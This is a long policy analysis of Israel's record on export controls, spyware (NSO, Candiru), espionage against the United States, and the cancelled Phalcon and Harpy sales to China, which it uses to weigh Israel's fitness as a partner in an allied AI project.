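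When the Saudi licence for Pegasus later expired, the defence ministry refused to renew it because of the kingdom's abuses, and without maintenance from NSO the Saudi systems began to crash. The Times of Israel (2022), citing another New York Times investigation, reports that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then phoned Netanyahu and got the licence renewed in exchange for opening Saudi airspace to Israeli flights. Netanyahu called the claim that Israel had traded such systems for favours a complete lie. If the report is right, Israel's licensing officials made a sound decision and the prime minister overruled them for a diplomatic gain. An allied project that relied on the same officials to keep its technology from third countries would face the risk that a prime minister would overrule them again.

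Amnesty International's *Court rejects bid to revoke notorious spyware firm NSO Group’s export licence* (2020) describes spyware attacks on journalists, activists and an Amnesty employee, with cases in Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Members and supporters of Amnesty asked an Israeli court to revoke NSO's export licence, but the court refused. The figure of about 50,000 people whom NSO's customers may have targeted comes from a leaked list of phone numbers, and a number's presence on that list doesn't prove that anyone hacked the phone.

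### The American blacklist and Israel's response

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO and Candiru to its Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that Washington considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) states that the two companies had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. Some of those governments had pursued critics living abroad. Since the listing, selling the two companies any product covered by American export rules has required a licence, which the bureau refuses by default. The listing places no restrictions on the Israeli government, which licensed the companies.

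A month later the press reported that someone had used NSO's software to hack the phones of nine US State Department officials in Uganda. The White House called the software a serious counterintelligence risk to American personnel, according to DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer*. NSO said it was investigating. The attacker's identity is unknown, but the case gave Washington a reason to object apart from human rights, because Israel had licensed the software for sale.

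Israel's defence ministry reacted within weeks, cutting the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37 (Orbach, 2021, *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*). Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Morocco and Mexico came off the list, and most of the countries left were Western. In December the ministry's export agency, DECA, began to require buyers to declare that they would use the products only against terrorism and serious crime (Forrester, *Israel tightens regulations around cyber exports*). American pressure clearly changed the rules, but it is less clear whether it changed how customers behaved, because a government can sign the declaration and still spy on its opponents.

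Evidence from Serbia suggests that at least one customer did something similar. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found with high confidence that a Pegasus user had hacked the phone of Vladan Đokić in 2026. Đokić is the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student protests against Serbia's government. The Citizen Lab and its partners also found that at least 14 people in Serbia had been targets of advanced spyware that year.

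### New owners and old lawsuits

The listing nearly ruined NSO. The company lost money for years, and in 2023 its lenders, who were owed about $500 million, handed its shares to a co-founder, Omri Lavie. By October 2025 Lavie had brought it close to breaking even and agreed to sell it for tens of millions of dollars to American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. The sale needed DECA's approval. Calcalist also notes that Simonds's film company had taken money from Chinese investors, including Tencent and a fund whose parent company controls Lenovo. A joint AI project would want to examine such connections before an Israeli supplier changed hands, even though they don't make this sale a transfer to China.

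The sale has since gone through, and NSO's new executive chairman is David Friedman, President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel. *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, 2026) reports that Friedman expects the administration to be open to using NSO's products. NSO had lobbied against its blacklisting for years, without success under President Biden, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump*. Biden also restricted the US government's use of commercial spyware in March 2023. NSO, now American-owned, was still on the US trade blacklist in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

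The US government's objection to spyware has weakened in other ways. The US immigration agency ICE has acknowledged using Graphite, a phone-hacking tool made by the Israeli-founded company Paragon. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026), senators questioned the Treasury's decision to lift sanctions on people connected with Intellexa, another spyware maker. The current administration may therefore hold NSO's record against Israel less than the last one did, although allies whose citizens were targets could still object.

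Candiru got around the listing more directly. The American investment fund Integrity Partners agreed to pay up to $30 million for its assets and moved them and all the employees to a new company that was not on the list. Calcalist's *Blacklisted spyware firm Candiru acquired by Integrity Partners in $30 million deal* reported in April 2025 that the second stage of the deal would follow once Israel transferred Candiru's export licences. The security firm Recorded Future has since tracked the company's spyware in several countries (*Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries*). The Entity List restricts a named company, but its engineers keep their know-how and can do the same work under another name.

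WhatsApp has had the most success in court. It sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users and won. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, but cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. NSO appealed, and CPJ, a group that defends journalists, joined ten other organisations in asking the appeals court to keep the ban (CPJ 2026).

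WhatsApp's owner, Meta, went back to court in June 2026, saying that NSO had broken the ban. Meta's investigator had found 23 new accounts with technical features that the company associates with NSO's testing. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton ruled in October that this was not clear and convincing evidence. WhatsApp had withheld details of its methods because publishing them would help spyware companies avoid detection. Apple had dropped its case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. An AI project that suspected a member's company of stealing from it might face the same choice between proving the theft and keeping its defences secret.

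A newer accusation is that NSO itself can see what its customers collect. On 2 December 2026 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that the owner of Pegasus "had full access" to what the previous Polish government had collected with it, including from Tusk's own communications. Polish prosecutors had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus the day before. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that NSO has long denied having such access and did not answer questions about Tusk's statement. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running part of the infrastructure and monitoring customers' systems. This does not prove that NSO staff read the messages, and Tusk did not accuse the Israeli government. Still, the prime minister of a NATO member has publicly said that an Israeli supplier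 could read the intelligence its software collected.

### Israeli spying on the United States

American officials have an older reason for caution. Jonathan Pollard, a civilian intelligence analyst for the US Navy, passed large numbers of classified documents to Israel until the FBI arrested him in November 1985. He received a life sentence and served 30 years. Israel apologised, described the operation as unauthorised and promised to disband the unit that had run it, but in 1998 it acknowledged that Pollard had been an official agent. When Pollard moved to Israel in 2020, Netanyahu met him at the airport.

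Israel has said since the Pollard affair that it does not spy on the United States, but American investigators have not always believed it. In 2005 a Pentagon analyst, Lawrence Franklin, pleaded guilty to passing secret information to two pro-Israel lobbyists and an Israeli diplomat, although Israel denied any part in espionage. In 2019 former American officials said that Israel had probably placed devices near the White House that imitate phone masts and intercept calls. Netanyahu denied it and said that he had ordered Israel's services to do no intelligence work in the United States. No public evidence settles the question. The Pollard case shows that Israel's first account of such an operation can be wrong and may take more than a decade to correct.

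### Whether Washington could clear Israeli specialists

An Israeli engineer who tested the project's defences would go home knowing which attacks had succeeded. Many veterans of Unit 8200 return to it for reserve duty, so an engineer who had served there could work for both the project and Israeli intelligence in the same year. Without Israel's help, American examiners could not check what the engineer did in the unit.

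British and American intelligence officers are also skilled at breaking into networks, and the United States has spied on allies, including Germany. That skill is therefore a poor reason to exclude Israel in particular. Britain has an advantage over Israel because British and American services have worked inside each other's systems for decades and have procedures for trusting each other's staff. Israel and the United States share a good deal of intelligence, but the Pollard and Pegasus cases, neither of which Washington learned about from Israel, give American examiners specific reasons to doubt Israeli assurances.

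How hard it would be for Washington to clear Israeli specialists depends on the job. They could work on deepfake detection or share warnings about new attacks without seeing any of the project's secrets. They could test a model's hacking ability on an isolated network without access to its weights. Experience like theirs is scarcest in protecting the weights from a hostile state, but that job also requires the most access, so Washington would find it hardest to clear them for it.

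## The Phalcon radar aircraft: a sale to China cancelled in 2000

Israel sold weapons to China for about twenty years before American pressure made it give up a sale. In July 2000 it called off a contract for the Phalcon, an airborne radar that would have helped China's air force in a war over Taiwan. Israel and the United States both said the system contained no American technology, so US export law did not cover it and Washington had to rely on threats. The two governments disagreed about when the United States had first objected.

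### The arms trade from 1979

In 1978 Israel had no diplomatic relations with China and banned arms exports to it. *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron, 2013) traces the change in arms policy to Shoul Eisenberg, an Israeli businessman with industrial projects across East Asia. Eisenberg told Israel's defence minister that he could get the country's arms companies into China. Prime Minister Menachem Begin and two senior ministers agreed to let the companies sell there because they feared losing Iran, a major customer whose government was collapsing, and did not expect Washington to object. Eisenberg received exclusive rights and a commission of more than 15%, and lent officials a private Boeing 707 for secret trips to China.

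By 2000 Israel and China had made more than sixty arms deals. Evron conservatively estimates their value at $1–2 billion. The Middle East Institute, New Delhi, cites a CIA figure of about $3 billion for 1983 to 1993 alone. The trade first became visible at a parade in Beijing in October 1984, when foreign military attachés saw Israeli-designed guns on Chinese tanks. After the Tiananmen Square massacre in June 1989, the United States suspended its own military sales to China. A year later American officials were calling Israel China's most important foreign supplier of advanced military technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Arms Technology Aids China* (1990). One official said Israel was selling over American objections.

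Israel confirmed its arms sales to China in October 1993, after the CIA had described them to a Senate committee (Los Angeles Times, *Israel Confirms It Has Been Selling Arms to China, as CIA Reported*). By then Russia was becoming China's main arms supplier. The Congressional Research Service ranks Israel as a secondary supplier in the 1990s.

Israel sold arms to China mainly for the money, because its own army buys too little to keep its arms industry in business. Evron calculates that exports bring in more than 70% of the industry's income. The sales also gave Israel some influence in Beijing. In the 1980s China agreed to stop supplying ballistic missiles to Arab countries, and Israel stopped selling arms to Taiwan in return. The influence was limited, since China also sold intermediate-range missiles to Saudi Arabia that decade.

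### Air-to-air missiles, a fighter and the Patriot

The main American suspicion was that Israel was passing on American technology along with its own. One example was the Python-3, an Israeli air-to-air missile that Israel sold to China, which produced a version called the PL-8. In March 1992 the Wall Street Journal reported that US intelligence had found a "high degree" of American technology, adapted from the Sidewinder missile, in the Python. *Off Target* (Emerson 1992), a review of the press coverage, argues that this was wrong. The two missiles differ in size, weight and warhead, and an Israeli military analyst told Emerson that Israel first sold the Python to China before it had the Sidewinder model in question.

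Israel said that it made one version of the Python missile with American parts for its own air force and another without them for export. But it refused to tell Washington who supplied the replacement parts, saying the Americans had tried to block such purchases before, so the State Department turned down its requests for export licences. The sale of Pythons to China is well documented, but the American government could not check which parts the missiles contained.

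The evidence that Israel helped China with a fighter, the J-10, is stronger. American officials compared the J-10 to the Lavi, a fighter that Israel had developed with $1.8 billion of US aid and abandoned in 1987. They concluded that Israel was helping China build the J-10 and that the plane used a great deal of American technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Says Israel Gave Combat Jet Plans to China*. Israel Aircraft Industries (IAI), the state-owned manufacturer, denied transferring any American technology illegally but would not say whether it had sold China Israeli technology from the Lavi.

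The State Department opened an investigation, and in January 1995, before it was complete, a spokesman said it had found no evidence of an illegal transfer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington Investigates Reports Israel Helped China Develop Jet* (1995) also quotes a senior Israeli official who admitted selling China "some technology on aircraft" under very small contracts. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. Launches an Investigation into Alleged Israeli Sales to China* reports that Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin then personally assured the US defense secretary that Israel had not passed on American technology.

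Later accounts describe more extensive help. According to John Golan's history of the Lavi, quoted in The National Interest's *Did Israel 'Transfer' Military Technology to Help China Build the J-10 Fighter?*, Israeli contractors supplied the aerodynamic and structural outlines of the J-10. The Washington Times (2008) cites a report in Jane's Defence Weekly that the Chinese developers had access to a Lavi prototype. In 1999 a US House committee also said in the Cox Report that Israel had helped with the fighter. According to Globes' *Congressional Report on Chinese Spying Indicates Israeli Involvement*, the committee believed that Israel had also passed on American guidance systems and aircraft electronics. Israeli involvement in the J-10 is therefore hard to doubt, but no public investigation has established which parts of the technology were American.

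On 12 March 1992 the Washington Times reported that Israel might have given China an American Patriot missile or the technology behind it. Patriots had defended Israel against Iraqi attacks a year earlier. Israel denied the allegation and asked for an inspection. A team of 17 Americans went to Israel, and on 2 April the State Department cleared Israel. The inspectors had found every missile intact, but they could not tell whether anyone had given China photographs or data, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Thursday, April 2, 1992* (1992). An inspection of AI chips in an Israeli data centre would have the same weakness, because it could show that no chips were missing but not whether anyone had copied the model that ran on them.

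The day before the State Department cleared Israel, the department's inspector general, Sherman Funk, accused a major recipient of American arms of a "systematic and growing pattern" of unauthorised transfers. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *State Dept. Clears Israel on Patriots*, the classified version of Funk's report named Israel, but the public version did not.

Funk's evidence is disputed. Emerson notes that the auditors only judged the intelligence reports credible and never traced a transfer. *Israeli Arms Transfers*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, cites a review by several US agencies that found almost none of the reports credible. *Selling US Weapons to China*, another opinion article in the same newspaper, stresses that Funk had described the intelligence community's evidence as "overwhelming". A congressional source told the Jewish Telegraphic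 Agency that any unauthorised sales seemed to involve items such as screws and bolts.

Menachem Maron, a former director general of Israel's defence ministry, told the agency that when Washington refused to license an American component, Israel replaced it with one of its own and went ahead with the export. This was legal, and it meant that export controls could remove American parts from an Israeli weapon without stopping the sale.

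### What the radar could do

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low-flying aircraft from a radar on the ground. *National Security Implications of Airborne Early Warning (AEW) Aircraft* (Bolkcom and Grimmett, 2001) reports that most surface radars cannot detect such aircraft beyond about 30 miles, while a radar flying at 30,000 feet can detect them up to 250 miles away. As a rule of thumb, the distance to the horizon in miles is the square root of twice the radar's height in feet, which gives about 245 miles at 30,000 feet.

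Radar aircraft such as the American E-3 carry a large disc that turns as it scans the sky. The Phalcon uses phased arrays, which are fixed panels of many small antennas. A computer sends the signal to each antenna with a slightly different delay, so that the waves reinforce one another in one direction. It can redirect the beam almost at once by changing the delays. Elta, a subsidiary of IAI, developed the system, which also intercepts electronic signals. A crew of 10 to 13 can direct fighters from the aircraft.

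China had no aircraft of this kind. Its Phalcon would have used an Il-76, a Russian transport plane. The Taiwan Strait is about 100 miles wide, so a Phalcon flying over the Chinese coast could have monitored all of Taiwan. Bolkcom and Grimmett count 48 modern Russian-built fighters in China's air force in 2001 and 240 modern fighters in Taiwan's, which also had four American Hawkeye radar planes to guide them. Radar aircraft would have helped China make up for some of that disadvantage.

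According to the Middle East Institute, China had bought Russian destroyers armed with supersonic anti-ship missiles, and some US Navy officials also worried that a Phalcon could help the ships find American aircraft carriers on their way to defend Taiwan.

Some analysts thought that a single Phalcon would change little. The Arms Control Association's *Mixed U.S. Signals on Israel-China Deal* pointed out that one plane can be in the air only part of the time. China would also have had to train crews from scratch and rely on Israel for maintenance. But China was thinking of buying four aircraft, which could have taken turns in the air and closed most of the gap in coverage. China would have used the first plane to learn how to operate the others, so the Americans had a reason to stop its sale even if it added little by itself.

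### From the first talks to the plane's arrival

Israel and China began negotiating the sale in about 1994, when Rabin was prime minister, and signed a contract in July 1996 under Netanyahu. Kumaraswamy, a scholar of Israeli foreign policy in New Delhi, emphasises that every prime minister from Rabin on supported the sale. On a visit to Moscow in March 1997, Netanyahu persuaded Russia to take part. The price was $250 million per aircraft, or about $1 billion for the planned four. But the aviation journalist Egozi reported that the signed contract covered only one, and the Middle East Institute describes the other three as an option China had not taken up.

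Accounts of when Israel told Washington about the deal differ by about two years. The Jerusalem Center's *The Phalcon Sale to China* (2002) says Israel raised the deal with the Americans in 1994, and they neither approved it nor objected. American officials said they had protested in 1995. Boese (2000), in *Israel Rebuffs U.S. Demand To Cancel China Arms Deal*, dates the notification to June 1996 and quotes a White House official who said the administration had raised the matter "regularly and repeatedly" since then.

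Even if the latest of these dates is correct, Washington knew about the sale before Israel signed the contract. According to Washington's own account of the 1995 protest, it had learned of the sale from Israel. This distinguishes the Phalcon from the Pollard and Pegasus cases and counts in Israel's favour, although informing Washington did not amount to obtaining its consent.

The dispute became public after the first Il-76 landed in Israel on 25 October 1999 to be fitted with its radar. On 12 November, State Department spokesman James Rubin said the US government had no reason to think the radar contained American-controlled technology, and that American law therefore could not prohibit the sale.

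### The pressure on Barak

Ehud Barak, who was also defence minister, inherited the contract when he became prime minister in 1999. US Defense Secretary William Cohen visited on 3 April 2000 and said at a joint press conference that the sale could change the balance in the Taiwan Strait. Barak answered that Israel knew it had to coordinate with the United States but had already signed a contract for one plane, as The Washington Times (2000) reported. A week later Cohen added that the technology might reach Israel's enemies in the Middle East through China.

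Three days after Cohen's visit, Trent Lott, the Republican Senate majority leader, and four other senior senators from both parties wrote to Barak. They hinted that Israel could lose a multi-billion-dollar aid package it hoped to receive as part of a peace agreement with Syria. In the House, Sonny Callahan, chairman of the foreign aid subcommittee, wanted to hold back $250 million, the price of one Phalcon, unless the Pentagon certified that the sale was harmless. This was only about 9% of the $2.82 billion that President Clinton had requested for Israel, but the proposal alarmed Israel, partly because some of the members of Congress who supported it were old friends.

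Rubin said on 10 April that the administration did not want to link aid to the sale. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Plans to Punish Israel for China Sales*, the Pentagon's spokesman had warned that further sales to China were more likely to affect particular technology programmes than general support for Israel. The Middle East Institute adds that American officials slowed approvals for a variety of defence projects. If US military aid to Israel ends, as President Trump announced in November 2026, Congress will no longer be able to use Callahan's threat. Congress and the Pentagon could still withhold technology, and they would have more to withhold if Israel joined an AI project.

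Barak held out for three more months. Clinton raised the sale at a meeting on 11 April, and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, arrived in Israel the same week. Israeli officials cancelled Jiang's visit to the IAI factory to make the trip look less military. According to Evron, Barak gave Jiang the impression that the deal would go ahead. At their press conference, Barak answered two questions about the deal that reporters had put to Jiang. Barak's government feared that China would respond to a cancellation by selling more weapons to Israel's enemies. It also expected a British or French company to take over the business.

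On 11 July, as the Camp David summit began, Barak told Clinton that Israel would not complete the sale, and Israel announced the decision the next day. Clinton was using the summit to try to broker a peace agreement between Israel and the Palestinians. Boese, in *Israel Halts Chinese Phalcon Deal*, cites an Israeli official who saw Cohen's visit and the growing opposition in Congress as the turning points. Ora Namir, a former Israeli ambassador to China, later said that the summit had depended on the cancellation, according to Al Bawaba's *China Files Colossal $2-billion Lawsuit Against Israel over Phalcon Deal* (2001). Both explanations may be right, because Barak wanted an agreement that only Washington could broker and would have to help pay for, and he could not risk starting the negotiations during a quarrel with Congress. Callahan dropped the proposal as soon as Israel's ambassador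 confirmed the cancellation.

### Sharon's letter and the compensation

When it cancelled the sale, Barak's government said it would look for ways to carry out the deal if circumstances changed, and some officials hoped that the next American president would allow it. After George W. Bush took office, Israeli officials asked for permission but were refused. In July 2001 the new prime minister, Ariel Sharon, wrote to Jiang that Israel would not reconsider, as the Arms Control Association's *Israel Cancels Radar Deal With China* reports. China tried once more to revive the deal that autumn. According to FlightGlobal, it hoped Washington would drop its opposition while seeking support for the war in Afghanistan.

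Israel and China argued over compensation until March 2002, when they settled on about $350 million. Israel National News reported that China at one stage demanded $2 billion and Israel offered $230 million. The same outlet later put China's demand at $1.2 billion. China had already paid between $190 million and $200 million, so more than half of the settlement was a refund, and the remaining amount, about $150 million to $160 million, was a penalty. Israel also returned the Il-76 without its radar.

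China blamed the United States more than Israel and did not retaliate economically. According to Evron, trade between China and Israel tripled in the five years after the cancellation. Israel's fear that other customers would stop trusting its arms companies also proved unfounded.

### Why Washington objected so late

Jonathan Adelman, an American professor who wrote the Jerusalem Center's analysis, argues that Washington changed its mind about China. In June 1998 Clinton was in Beijing talking about a strategic partnership. Over the next two years an American plane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Cox Report accused China of stealing nuclear secrets, and Taiwan elected a president from a party that favoured independence. The sale that officials had tolerated in 1998 looked dangerous by 2000, which was also an election year. This explains the timing of the public campaign well,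 but it explains less about the earlier period. American officials already had good reason to worry about a Chinese radar aircraft in March 1996, when China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan four months before Israel signed the contract.

Poor communication explains some of the rest. In June 2000 an American official told Israel's defence ministry that the US embassy had delivered a written protest in 1995 to David Ivry, then the ministry's director general. The ministry found no such letter in its archives, and Ivry did not remember receiving one. Al Bawaba's *US Document on China Deal Disappeared* (2000), which relays the story from the newspaper Haaretz, does not report that the Americans produced a copy. Someone at the ministry may have lost or hidden the letter, or the protest may have been weaker than American officials later claimed.

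Israel's export licensing system made such a failure more likely. The defence ministry unit that issued the licences was also responsible for promoting arms sales, and the foreign ministry had little say. Kumaraswamy thinks Israel should have foreseen the trouble in any case, and lists twelve official American reports from 1990 to 1999 that showed concern about Israel's conduct or China's military. In a 1996 report, the US Congress's auditors said that an unnamed ally, which most readers took to be Israel, spied aggressively on the United States and sold or traded what it learned.

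Some Israelis suspected that the United States had a commercial motive for opposing the sale, but this is a poor explanation. An Israeli industry source told FlightGlobal that American and Israeli arms companies often compete in the same markets. They did in general, but American sanctions had kept American companies from selling weapons to China since 1989, so none of them could have taken over the Phalcon contract. Israel's rivals for it were British and French, and China turned to a Russian supplier after the cancellation. Kumaraswamy also points out that Washington later approved a Phalcon sale to India, which suggests that it objected to the customer and not to Israel's success.

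The most likely account combines the first two explanations. American officials probably did complain before 1999, but quietly and without making threats, because good relations with China mattered more to them at the time. Israeli officials had heard such complaints about earlier sales and had faced no consequences for ignoring them, so they took the lack of a threat as permission. In an AI project, the United States should therefore state at the start which transfers it will not accept, in a document that both governments keep.

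### Whether it mattered that the technology was Israeli

Israel argued mainly that it had developed the Phalcon itself, which the American government conceded. Israel also said that it had told Washington about the sale, that American law did not apply, and that it was entitled to sell its own products. Israelis complained of a double standard, because the United States had sold radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia in the 1980s over Israel's objections.

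Kumaraswamy replies that much of Israel's arms industry grew with the help of American technology and money, even where a particular product contains neither. This is true, but it would be hard to turn into a rule, because a licensing office can check a radar for American components, but nobody can measure how much twenty years of American aid contributed to an engineer's skill.

Because of the technology's origin, the United States could not block the sale by refusing a licence. It stopped the sale by using its aid, its technology and its role as a mediator as leverage. Two weeks after the cancellation, Clinton announced a review of relations with Israel, which reportedly included talks about American vetting of Israeli arms sales to China, India, Pakistan and Russia. The two governments set up consultation channels, but Israel made few changes to its licensing system until a dispute over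 the Harpy drone in 2005.

### What China built afterwards

When Israel sent its regrets to China in 2001, the Israeli defence ministry still called the American objections a mistake and predicted that China would buy a similar system from Russia or France, or develop one itself. By then China had turned to Russia. The Arms Control Association's *China Seeks Airborne Radar From Russia* reported talks about up to five radar planes in November 2000. They were upgraded versions of the A-50, which also uses the Il-76 but has an older, rotating radar. Bolkcom and Grimmett cite press reports of an agreement for at least four, with a planned range of 250 miles, up from the A-50's 140.

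China eventually built its own radar aircraft, the KJ-2000, which first flew in 2003 and entered service in the middle of the decade. It is an Il-76 with three fixed phased-array panels inside a non-rotating dome, and it does much the same job as the aircraft Israel had agreed to deliver. China made only a handful because it depended on Russia for the planes. It then put phased-array radars on smaller Chinese transports to make the KJ-200 and later the KJ-500, and has built the KJ-500 in much larger numbers.

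Israel's prediction was therefore right, but the cancellation still delayed China's first modern radar aircraft by about five years, since the first Phalcon was due for delivery in 2000. Taiwan had such aircraft during those years. However, China ended up with aircraft that it could repair, improve and produce on its own, whereas it would have needed Israel's help to maintain the Phalcons. The cancellation did not necessarily cause the Chinese programme, because China might have developed its own aircraft anyway, and perhaps faster with an Israeli one to study.

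A five-year delay would matter a great deal in AI, where models improve much faster than radar aircraft do, but it would be harder to obtain. The Il-76 stood in Israel for almost nine months while the American and Israeli governments argued, and Israel could still send it back without the radar. Model weights and training methods can leave a country without any physical shipment, so Washington would probably find out about a transfer too late to stop it.

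## The Harpy drone dispute, the export law that followed and two later leaks

In the 1990s, Israel sold China the Harpy, a drone that attacks radars. The United States knew about the sale and let it go ahead, but in December 2004 it accused Israel of upgrading the drones while claiming to do routine maintenance. The United States suspended joint weapons projects until Israel agreed to tighten its export controls, and in 2007 Israel passed a new export control law. The law is the best evidence that Israel's export control system has changed since Israel cancelled the Phalcon sale, so its wording and how Israel has applied it in later cases matter to an allied AI project.

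### How the Harpy attacks a radar

The Harpy is a drone that attacks radars, which give away their position whenever they transmit. Soldiers launch it from a vehicle well behind the front, and it flies to a chosen area and circles until its sensor picks up a radar signal. It then dives at the source and explodes with a 32-kilogram warhead, according to Flight International. *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (Shichor, 2005) gives its range as 500 kilometres, about three times the width of the Taiwan Strait.

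A radar crew can protect itself from a fast anti-radar missile by switching off its radar for a minute or two, but a Harpy drone can circle and wait for the radar to come back on. The crew must then choose between leaving the radar off, which lets enemy aircraft through, and turning it on again, which attracts the drone. A Harpy can therefore weaken an air defence without hitting anything. Its main limitation is that it cannot find a radar that stays off.

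The manufacturer, IAI, was developing a version without this limitation. It would have an optical sensor as well as the radio one, and a datalink through which soldiers on the ground could assign each drone a target. American officials came to suspect that China was about to receive something similar.

### The sale and the exercise in Fujian

Flight International dates China's purchase of the Harpy to 1994. Shichor, an Israeli specialist on China, writes that Israel and China negotiated the deal in the mid-1990s and that by 1999 Israel had reportedly sold about 100 Harpies for $55–70 million. The drones cost roughly $600,000 each, and all of them together cost much less than a single Phalcon.

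Israel told Washington about the sale. According to Shichor, the Americans were upset but did not explicitly object. FlightGlobal reports that Israeli officials later maintained that Washington had consented. As with the Phalcon, Israel treated the lack of a clear refusal as permission.

The deal became public in July 2002, when the Washington Times reported that several Harpies had taken part in a Chinese military exercise in southern Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. In January 2003 Israel agreed to an American request to suspend all talks on arms exports to China. A commission that advises the US Congress on China criticised the Harpy sale in June 2004. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* reports that the commission considered the drones a significant threat to command centres on Taiwan and to American forces in the region. Israel's defence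 ministry replied that the accusations rested on "erroneous information".

### Repair or upgrade

In 2003 Israel had also agreed to do some work on China's Harpies, and the components probably reached Israel in August 2004. By December the Pentagon believed the work went beyond maintenance.

According to Israel, China wanted to renew its stock of spare parts, and Israel informed Washington. Arms manufacturers normally repair the weapons they sell and supply spare parts for them, so a government that had accepted the original sale would have little reason to object. FlightGlobal reports a similar Israeli claim that IAI was only refurbishing old drones.

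American sources told Flight International that China had signed a contract with IAI in 2003 to upgrade the drones. According to the Arms Control Association, US officials feared that IAI would add sensors able to find radars even after they were switched off. Washington considered the upgrade a new sale. It argued that Israel should have sought US approval under understandings the two governments had reached after the Phalcon dispute, and that the work also broke Israel's January 2003 undertaking.

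According to Shichor, Israel apparently regarded the upgrading as part of the original contract, which predated both undertakings. If so, Israel was claiming a right to upgrade the drones, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that IAI was only replacing worn parts. IAI was therefore probably planning some kind of upgrade, but there is no public proof that it included the new sensors, and neither government has published the contract. The line between replacing parts and upgrading is also blurred in practice, because a company that services ten-year-old electronics often has to fit newer and better parts.

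The accounts also differ on whether the dispute involved American technology. Shichor and Flight International both write that the Harpy contained none, but FlightGlobal reports an American claim that the upgrade used new technology the United States had shared with Israel. Shichor thinks the Pentagon must also have worried about leaks from joint US–Israeli work on an even more advanced model. These statements could all be true, because the drones China bought could have been entirely Israeli while the planned improvements were partly American. The American government has not said publicly which technology it meant.

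An allied AI project would have the same difficulty with software updates. Suppose an Israeli company sells an AI system to a foreign customer, and some of its engineers then spend two years at the project. When they return, the company sends the customer an update under the old contract. Nobody could tell from the update alone whether it used anything the engineers had learned at the project. The membership agreement would have to treat each significant update as a new export.

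### What Washington suspended

The United States demanded that Israel stop the work and keep the Chinese components. To enforce this, it suspended cooperation with the Israeli air force on the Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35, and on equipment for ground troops. Haaretz reported in June 2005 that Washington had also demanded details of more than 60 recent security deals between Israel and China. According to FlightGlobal's summary of Haaretz's reporting, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had approved the sanctions, and the Americans believed that Israeli officials had lied to them.

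In May 2005 the House of Representatives added to the pressure by passing a defence bill that would have barred the Pentagon for five years from buying anything from a company that transferred arms to China. The Arms Control Association noted that the ban could hurt Israel's defence industry, one of the country's largest industries.

Israel began to make concessions before there was any agreement. In March 2005 Defence Minister Shaul Mofaz told the heads of about fifty defence companies that they needed written permission to negotiate with China or travel there. After meeting Rumsfeld, Mofaz admitted that Israel might have to abandon the Harpy work.

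The sanctions over the Harpy withheld access to joint projects, above all an aircraft Israel wanted to fly, and did not depend on military aid. A similar sanction would probably hurt a member of an AI project more, because it would miss a good deal of progress if it lost access to a frontier model for six months.

It is unclear what happened to the Chinese components. Haaretz reported in June 2005 that Israel would keep them and expected to pay compensation, but Breaking Defense writes that Israel sent the Harpies back that year without upgrades. FlightGlobal cites another Haaretz report that IAI had supplied drones to China against American wishes.

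China protested much less than it had over the Phalcon. Lu Jing, a Chinese diplomat in Tel Aviv, told The Jerusalem Post in February 2005 that China now understood that Israel's government was not solely to blame. China could also be patient because it already had most or all of the drones. Shichor expected China to develop its own version before long, and China has since built the ASN-301, a very similar anti-radar drone.

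### The understanding of August 2005

On 16 August 2005 Israel and the United States announced that their defence ministries had signed a memorandum of understanding. The text is classified, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* describes what officials made public. Israel would follow parts of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary system for coordinating national controls on weapons and dual-use technology, without becoming a member. It had already offered to do so for dual-use sensors and lasers. It would also pass new legislation, reorganise its licensing system and consult the United States closely about possible sales to sensitive countries, particularly China. In return, the United States would gradually restore cooperation on long-range projects as Israel carried out its promises.

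Israel did not promise to notify the United States before every export or get its approval. "It doesn't create any veto power for the United States," said Major Paul Swiergosz, a Pentagon spokesman. The text is secret, so outsiders cannot check this.

Press accounts describe something close to a US veto over Israeli security exports to China. The Times of Israel's *10 Israelis set to be indicted for illegally exporting missiles to China* states that Israel has not exported security products to China without Washington's approval since the Phalcon and Harpy disputes. A security official at an Israeli arms company told Breaking Defense that companies had strict orders to avoid any contact with China that had a "smell of security or defense".

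Both descriptions are probably accurate. Israel seems to have kept the legal right to sell arms to China but chosen not to use it because it remembers the sanctions. This gives the United States most of the benefits of a veto, but only while Israeli governments expect a sale to have similar consequences. It also leaves companies that have done nothing to offend Washington without legal certainty about what they may sell.

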